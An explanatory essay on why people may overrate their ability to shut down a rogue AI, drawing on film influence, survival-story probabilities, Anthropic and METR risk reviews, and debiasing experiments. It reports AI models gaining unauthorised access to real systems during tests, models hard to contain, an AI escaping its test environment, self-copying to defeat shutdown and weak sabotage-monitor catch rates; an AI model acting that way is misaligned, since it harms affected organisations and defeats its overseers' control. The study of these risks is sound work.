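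People don't always notice failures quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to be simulations, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records, but missed the fourth, from January 2026, until August. A later search of roughly 481 million records found nothing else as serious. All four failures were visible to anyone who looked in the right place, but a delay of about seven months in noticing one would be far too long in a real emergency.

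An early failure could also lead governments to act before a stronger system arrives. Cappelen and colleagues mention the *Hindenburg* disaster, which ended the development of airships. However, cars kill more than a million people a year, and no government has banned them. Cappelen and colleagues also worry that a successful rescue might do harm in the long run. In their scenario, safety technology stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody restricts further development, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Each successful shutdown of a weak system would give people more confidence in off switches without showing that the switches work on a strong one.

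### What Go players proved

People have beaten machines that were far better than them at the board game Go. In March 2016 Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, lost four games out of five to the program AlphaGo but won the fourth with a move that the program handled badly. More surprisingly, in February 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that normally beats the best professionals. He drew its play to other parts of the board while slowly surrounding a large group of its stones, a danger it failed to detect.

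This is a real underdog victory of the kind film writers like to invent, won by exploiting a hidden weakness. It shows that a machine can be superhuman on average without being superhuman everywhere. The weakness was also not easy to repair. Researchers later tried several ways of making Go programs more robust, but newly trained attacking programs still beat the improved versions.

But a computer program helped find the weakness that Pelrine exploited. Researchers had trained it to attack KataGo, and it played more than a million games in search of a flaw. Pelrine then learned the method and used it without a computer's help. He could practise against an opponent that did not learn from its defeats, and losing had no consequences for him. People who have to stop a rogue AI might get only one attempt, against a system they could never study in that situation. The Go results should make us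 more confident that advanced AI will have weaknesses, but only slightly more confident that someone will find and use one in time.

### Four ways to survive

Emergency measures are only one way humanity might avoid destruction by AI. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish four "survival stories" and argue that anyone who dismisses the danger must rely on at least one of them. They use "destruction" loosely, to include a lasting population collapse or people losing the ability to control their own lives, and consider a period of a few thousand years.

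| Survival story | What saves humanity | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientists never manage to build an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity | AI may help to improve AI, and millions of human-level systems could be dangerous without being superintelligent |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research into such an AI | Countries and companies are racing each other, and many doubt the danger |
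| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity | AI systems and people may compete for resources and control, and current training methods are weak |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable any AI that has such a goal | Every safeguard can fail, and small risks add up |

Last-resort countermeasures fall under oversight in the table, as does monitoring. Many people who feel safe may be relying on something in a different row. For example, someone who thinks AI will never surpass human intelligence is counting on something close to a technical plateau.

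Cappelen and colleagues are pessimistic about oversight because it has to keep working. For example, if people stop a dangerous AI 99% of the time and have to do so on 100 separate occasions, their chance of succeeding every time is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. To have a 95% chance of succeeding every time, they would need to succeed on about 99.95% of occasions. Cappelen and colleagues mention that powerful AI systems might happen to go wrong whenever they try to destroy us, as in the endings of many films, but humanity would need that luck every time.

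This argument is weaker over shorter periods. A film hero has to win only once, and a policymaker trying to get through the next decade may not face a hundred crises. The calculation also treats the crises as independent and any failure as fatal, but an early failure might be small enough to recover from. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that AI may help make other AI safer, but they expect periods when new dangers outpace the safeguards.

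To estimate the overall danger, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each story fails, assuming that the ones before it have failed too. If each story has a 50% chance of success, the chance of destruction is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 6.25%. It falls to 0.01% for an optimist who gives each story a 90% chance, and rises to about 66% for a pessimist who gives each a 10% chance. They consider the optimist's figures unreasonable given the difficulties, and judge the danger to be at least 5%. Their inputs are illustrative, not measured, so the method is better at showing which assumptions matter than at producing a reliable total.

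The calculation also shows how much confidence in off switches can matter. If someone keeps the other three stories at 50% but raises her estimate for oversight from 50% to 90%, her estimate of destruction falls from 6.25% to 1.25%. She would need good evidence for that change. Oversight matters in this calculation only after the other three stories have failed, so the evidence would have to concern an AI that is already powerful and has a reason to destroy humanity. Her experience of closing a frozen program on a laptop is little evidence about such an AI.

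### Where things stand in late 2026

Recent assessments support some confidence about existing models, but that confidence may not extend to more capable ones. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. They thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training.

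They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that the company left out of the public version. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but it removed none.

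Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is cautious about the chances of catching a hostile model. It calls severe, hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour "very unlikely", but rates catastrophic harm from such misalignment as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". In the philosophers' terms, Anthropic was relying more on alignment than on oversight.

In November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the risk that AI will speed up its own development. The review drew on far more private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

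Newer models may be harder to control. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies, who said recent advances had made unreleased models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders believed the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

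The sources were anonymous, and people worried about safety may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Failing to contain a model in a test is also different from being unable to switch it off, because staff may still control all the computers it runs on. But an off switch is only useful if the model is contained, since a model that gets out may reach computers its owner can't turn off. Mills also mentions that an unreleased version of Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than 150 years. Results like this make a technical plateau harder to count on.

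The right level of confidence therefore depends heavily on the system. A person who was 95% sure in July that Anthropic's staff could shut down a model on the company's own computers may well have been right, provided the staff noticed a problem. Given how many obstacles Vermeer found, 95% would be far too high for an AI that is more capable than its makers and has spread to other people's machines. The evidence doesn't justify near-certainty that people would fail either, because such an AI might still have exploitable flaws or depend on hardware that people control. But the third of researchers in Field's survey who agreed that we can "always" turn off a badly behaved AI were overconfident if they meant future systems as well as present ones.

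## What could correct the bias?

Lowering people's confidence makes their judgments more accurate only if they were overconfident. If the real chance of stopping a certain AI is 60%, a remedy that lowers everyone's estimate by 20 points moves a person who began at 90% closer to the truth and a person who began at 50% further from it. Psychologists have tested several remedies for the influence of stories and for overconfidence in general, but no known experiment has applied any of them to beliefs about stopping an AI. Most of the existing experiments measured how far people's answers moved, which is easier than measuring whether the answers became more accurate.

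### Remembering where examples come from

Shrum proposed that television influences people because they rarely consider where their examples came from. If so, a reminder should help. Shrum, Wyer and O'Guinn (1998) tested such reminders, called source priming, in the two studies of *The Effects of Television Consumption on Social Perceptions*. Drawing people's attention to television before they made their estimates reduced its influence, which suggests that people can discount fictional examples but usually don't think to.

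In a later experiment, Shrum told some students to answer as accurately as possible because the experimenter would grade their answers. This also weakened the link between viewing and beliefs. Meltzer and Schnauber (2015), in *Specific Situations or Specific People?*, tried a gentler instruction. They asked German adults to estimate figures such as the share of police officers in the workforce and the share of crimes involving weapons, telling half to answer spontaneously and half to take their time and think. Among the 676 people in the analysis, heavy viewers gave higher estimates, and the instruction to think had no detectable effect on this difference. The instruction may have been too weak, since people who received it rated the importance of getting the answer right at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the others.

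A reminder might even strengthen the bias. In a dissertation, Busselle (1997) had some people recall examples and say where each one came from before they made their estimates. Television viewing was related to four of the five estimates in that group, but not among people who made their estimates first. Perhaps recalling the examples made them easier to bring to mind, and this outweighed the reminder that they came from television. In Young and Carpenter's survey on autonomous weapons, keen science fiction fans similarly opposed the weapons more strongly when they had just listed the films they had seen. A pollster who asks people which films about AI they remember before asking about off switches could therefore increase the films' influence on their answers.

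Even a reminder that works may not make beliefs about AI more accurate. People who set television aside when they estimate crime can still draw on the news and their own experience, but those who set films aside when they think about a rogue AI have little left to go on. In the earlier calculation with ten remembered films, a woman who gave them no weight returned to her starting estimate of 50%, which was only a guess. People can also overcorrect. Meltzer and Schnauber note that careful thought has sometimes reversed the usual pattern, so that heavy viewers gave answers further from the world shown on television than light viewers did.

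### Warning people about fiction

Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio tried three ways to stop readers from picking up false facts in stories. Warning readers that the stories contained errors did not help. Marsh and Fazio suspected that readers were too busy following the text to check it, so they compared stories written for twelve-year-olds with stories written for eighteen-year-olds. Readers of the easier stories were just as likely to repeat the errors. According to *Learning errors from fiction*, only the third method, having readers press a key every time they noticed an error, reduced the number of errors they later repeated, though they still repeated some. Dreyer (2013), summarising the experiments for a blog on the psychology of fiction, adds that readers' answers still included about 5% of the errors they had noticed.

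Giving people more time doesn't help either. Houghton, Poirier and Klin (2022) report in *Credible narrators and misinformed readers* that readers made more errors when Fazio and Marsh presented a story more slowly. A notice before a film saying that real computers don't work this way would therefore probably do little. Viewers might learn less from the film if they had to press a key at every implausible moment, but hardly anyone would watch it that way.

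Changing the story may work better than warning the reader. In the first of three experiments, Houghton and colleagues had 72 students read two stories, one told by a narrator with an excellent memory and the other by a forgetful, irresponsible one. Some versions contained false claims, such as that the Atlantic is the world's largest ocean. Readers later repeated fewer of the unreliable narrator's false claims but remembered both narrators' true claims equally well, so they had become more accurate, not just more suspicious. A film-maker could apply this by giving the line "just cut the power" to a character who is usually wrong. But viewers mostly infer that a shutdown works from seeing it work, and an unreliable speaker would not change what they see.

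Warnings given afterwards have a better record in research on eyewitness memory. In these experiments, people see an event, such as an accident, and then hear misleading details about it. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* cites a meta-analysis by Blank and Launay in which warnings reduced the resulting errors. Warnings that identified the misleading details worked better than general ones, and explaining how misinformation affects memory also helped. A warning to filmgoers could be similarly specific, pointing out that HAL had no copy elsewhere and that a real AI might. The comparison is imperfect because an eyewitness can go back to her own memory of the accident, while filmgoers have no memory of shutting down a superhuman AI.

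The most encouraging result comes from research on persuasion by AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that such systems can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Without the warning, people moved about 8 points towards the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced this shift by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable extra benefit.

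A few sentences of warning may have worked here, when warnings about fiction had failed, because they told people something new. The people in this experiment were about to talk to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and many may not have known that someone could give a chatbot such instructions. Readers already know that a story is invented, so a warning tells them less. Orchinik and Rand studied political attitudes, and they caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs, such as whether a shutdown would succeed. Their warning also came immediately before the conversation, whereas most people saw *The Terminator* years ago.

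The warning halved the chatbot's persuasive effect, but that doesn't show it made people's beliefs more accurate. If the chatbot had been giving people good evidence, the warning might have kept them from learning from it. Orchinik and Rand checked for one kind of general distrust and found that trust in AI fell by less than a point, which could easily be chance. They have not yet tested whether warned people still listen to an AI that is right. A warning about AI films would need a similar test, because *The Terminator* may mislead viewers about humans' chances of a comeback and still give them a fair idea of why a machine would resist its operators.

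### Explaining how the switch would work

Another remedy is to ask people to explain what they believe, whatever the source of the belief. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked students how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of these devices worked, the students rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, including the plots of films. A viewer may therefore judge correctly that she knows how Dave Bowman shuts down HAL but overestimate how well she understands how anyone would shut down an AI in a data centre.

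Philip Fernbach and colleagues applied the method to politics in 2013. They asked Americans to explain how policies such as cap and trade for carbon emissions would work. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower and took less extreme positions. People who instead listed reasons for their positions did not become more moderate.

The second half of this result has not held up well. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio reported three preregistered replications in 2021, with just over 1,000 participants in total. As in the original study, explaining a policy made people think they understood it less, but their positions did not become detectably more moderate. Someone might likewise admit that she can't explain how a shutdown would work and still give it a 90% chance of success, because she assumes that engineers know what she doesn't. That assumption is often sensible. Airline passengers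 are right to expect the plane to stay up, though few of them can explain how it does.

It may therefore be better to ask for a probability at each step as well as an explanation. Suppose a woman says there is a 90% chance that people could shut down a rogue AI running in several data centres. Asked how, she describes five steps, and she thinks each is 90% likely to succeed if the earlier ones have.

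| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice that the AI is acting against their wishes | 90% | 90% |
| Managers order a shutdown in time | 90% | 81% |
| Engineers find every computer it is running on | 90% | 73% |
| The shutdown works on all of those computers | 90% | 66% |
| Checks confirm that no copy is still running | 90% | 59% |

Multiplying the five figures gives 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, so her first answer and her five later answers can't all be right. To keep 90% overall, she would have to rate each step at about 98%. When she rates the switch again, she might settle on 59% or decide that she was too pessimistic about some of the steps. The exercise can also increase confidence, since a man who began at 40% and gave the same five answers would have to raise his estimate.

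People often misjudge such chains unless they do the multiplication. In the early 1970s, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice of two bets. One paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other paid out if they drew seven red marbles in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back each time. Most people chose the second bet, although its chance of winning is 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or about 48%.

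She also found an error in the opposite direction, with people underestimating how much repeated attempts help. They preferred the even bet to one that paid out if at least one of seven draws was red, from a bag with 10% red marbles, even though that bet wins 52% of the time. The table above likewise underestimates the engineers' chances if they have more than one way to stop the AI. Suppose that once staff notice the danger, they have two independent plans, each requiring the last four steps and so having a 66% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 88%. Multiplying by the 90% chance of noticing gives 79%. If an AI that defeats one plan is likely to defeat the other for the same reason, the true figure is between 59% and 79%.

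The result also depends on the number of steps, which is partly arbitrary. Someone who divides the same shutdown into ten steps and again gives each a 90% chance will get 35% overall, though she has learned nothing new about the AI. The method is easy to abuse, because anyone who wants a low answer can keep adding steps. Each figure has to reflect how hard that step is, so smaller steps should usually get higher figures.

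The list is useful because evidence can replace the guesses. Scribner reported a test of Anthropic's sabotage monitor in which the average catch rate was at most 47%. If the woman used that figure for the first step and kept her other four guesses, her total would fall to 31%. She might reasonably object that the test involved simulated attacks and an older model, or that staff have other ways to notice sabotage. But she would then be arguing about a monitor, which people can test, instead of comparing her general faith in engineers with someone else's. Officials work through much the same questions in tabletop exercises. In Field's survey, AI researchers who knew more about oversight trusted off switches less, although their doubts may have come before their knowledge.

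### Supposing that it failed

People can also be asked to argue against their own view. In a 1984 experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, students with strong views on the death penalty read about two studies, one favouring each side. Students normally find more fault with the study they dislike. This bias remained when they were asked to be fair and unbiased, but disappeared when they were asked whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if its results had favoured the other side.

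That experiment measured fairness, but Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had measured accuracy four years earlier, using two-choice general knowledge questions. When people wrote down a reason their chosen answer might be wrong, their confidence better matched how often they were right. Writing a reason in favour of the answer did not help, probably because people had already thought of such reasons.

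For AI, the exercise would ask someone confident of human control to suppose that a shutdown had failed and explain why. Perhaps the AI had copied itself the week before, or the managers had spent two days arguing about the cost. Someone convinced that humanity would lose should be asked to suppose that the shutdown had worked, and might answer that the AI depended on chips it could not replace. Asking only the confident people would lower the average estimate of humanity's chances, whatever the true chances were.

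Asking people for too many reasons why a shutdown might fail can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to list either two or ten ways a historical event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable, apparently because they found the task so hard. Similarly, people asked for twelve examples of their own assertiveness take the difficulty as a sign that they are less assertive. Many ways for a shutdown to fail may be especially hard to imagine, because people don't foresee a superior planner's best moves. A person who thinks of two failures and struggles to find eight more could end up more confident in the off switch than before.

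### Finding something to compare it with

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a group of similar past cases, and ask how often the outcome occurred in it, which replaces a vivid example with a count. Some of the best evidence that such habits improve accuracy comes from a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues gave some participants about an hour of training in reference classes and other techniques. On questions about world politics, the trained forecasters' Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, were 6% to 11% lower than those of untrained forecasters. The improvement is modest, but the researchers could compare every forecast with the real outcome, which few of the other experiments on these remedies could do.

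It is hard to choose the right reference class for AI. One candidate is ordinary software, which engineers shut down every day and almost never fail to. Another is computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. An international group of companies and researchers worked to contain the Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, but it was still on many computers years later. Conficker had no intelligence and could not plan, so an AI might be harder to remove. But a large AI model needs far more computing power than a worm, so fewer computers could run it.

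A forecaster who can't choose between reference classes can take a weighted average of their success rates. Suppose, with invented figures, that shutdowns succeed 99% of the time for ordinary software and 30% of the time for worms. Giving the software comparison 80% of the weight produces an estimate of 85%, while giving it 20% produces 44%. The historical record doesn't determine the weights, so two careful people can use the same classes and disagree by 41 points. But they can trace their disagreement to whether the AI is more like a program on a known machine or a worm on thousands of unknown ones, a question that can be answered for some systems.

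This also suggests testing whether a remedy helps people judge which AI systems can be controlled, rather than just whether it lowers their confidence. Researchers could describe several systems to participants, from a model on a single company server to one that has already copied itself abroad. A good remedy should leave people confident about controlling the first and make them doubtful about controlling the second. If it lowers both estimates by the same amount, it has made people more pessimistic without helping them distinguish between the systems.

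### Telling different stories

The blog post *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* proposes a quick check for forecasts influenced too much by fiction. It recommends being a little more sceptical of a prediction if it could be the plot of a successful film, would mean living in interesting times if it came true, and would happen within the next three or four decades. The post compares *Contagion*, a 2011 film in which a virus kills at least a quarter of those infected and society comes close to collapse, with the much milder COVID-19 pandemic nine years later.

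The same example also shows how the check can mislead. Someone who dismissed the idea of a global pandemic because it sounded like a film would have been wrong about the event, even if she was right about the death rate. An AI breaking out of its test environment also sounds like a film, but one did in July 2026. A rogue AI and a last-minute rescue both make good plots, so the check gives a reason to doubt both but doesn't show which to doubt more. Nobody has tested whether people who use these questions make better forecasts.

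In a post called "Tell Your Anti-Story", the economist Robin Hanson recommends a more active exercise, in which a person deliberately tells a story that goes against the one she finds natural. For somebody raised on *The Terminator*, the anti-story might be one in which the heroine reaches the machine in time and destroys it, but finds that this no longer matters. The exercise resembles considering the opposite, but a full story is easier to picture than a bare reason, so it might do more to offset a vivid film.

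Professional writers could do this on a larger scale, though recent efforts to commission new AI fiction have asked for hopeful stories instead. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* describes several such efforts supported by the Future of Life Institute, whose staff complained that early articles about their work always had a Terminator in them. A worldbuilding competition asked teams to imagine futures with friendly AI, including one in which an AI manages the fair distribution of goods. A scriptwriting contest rewarded television scripts about fair uses of AI. The winning script is set in a town where AI serves every resident equally, until a rare murder shakes the community.

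Some supporters argue that hopeful stories could also improve how AI behaves. Scientific American cites a study in which people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative drew more hostile behaviour from it. Better behaviour would be a reason to write such stories even if they didn't make people's forecasts more accurate. But a story in which AI never turns on anyone does not correct overconfidence about stopping an AI that has turned on people. It might lower perceived threat without changing perceived efficacy, or make an off switch seem unnecessary. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's work on imagined futures, says that "you can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine," which would justify bleaker stories as well.

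The objection to any counter-story is that a tale of human defeat is also fictional evidence. Return to the woman who remembers ten films, eight of which humans win, and who gives each film a tenth of the weight of a real case. Her estimate of humanity's chances rises from 50% to 60%. If a well-meaning producer then shows her six films in which the machine wins, she has eight victories and eight defeats to remember, and her estimate becomes:

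(1 + 0.8) / (2 + 1.6) = 50%

Her estimate is back where it started, but she learned no more about real machines from the six new films than from the first ten. If the true chance is 60%, the producer has made her estimate less accurate. Six more defeats would lower it to 43%, and the method provides no way to decide when to stop.

A counter-story may not be the most effective way to correct a false belief. *You don't have to tell a story!*, a registered report, compared corrections in story form with plain factual ones and found no general advantage for the stories. A short explanation that some AI systems run in several data centres at once might work as well as a film about such a system, without giving people an invented ending to remember.

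Stories of human defeat are easier to defend when people use them to raise a question and then look for the answer elsewhere. A film in which cutting the power fails because the AI has already copied itself gives viewers something specific to check, namely whether existing systems can copy themselves and whether anyone would notice. Reagan used *WarGames* this way when he asked General Vessey whether its plot could really happen.
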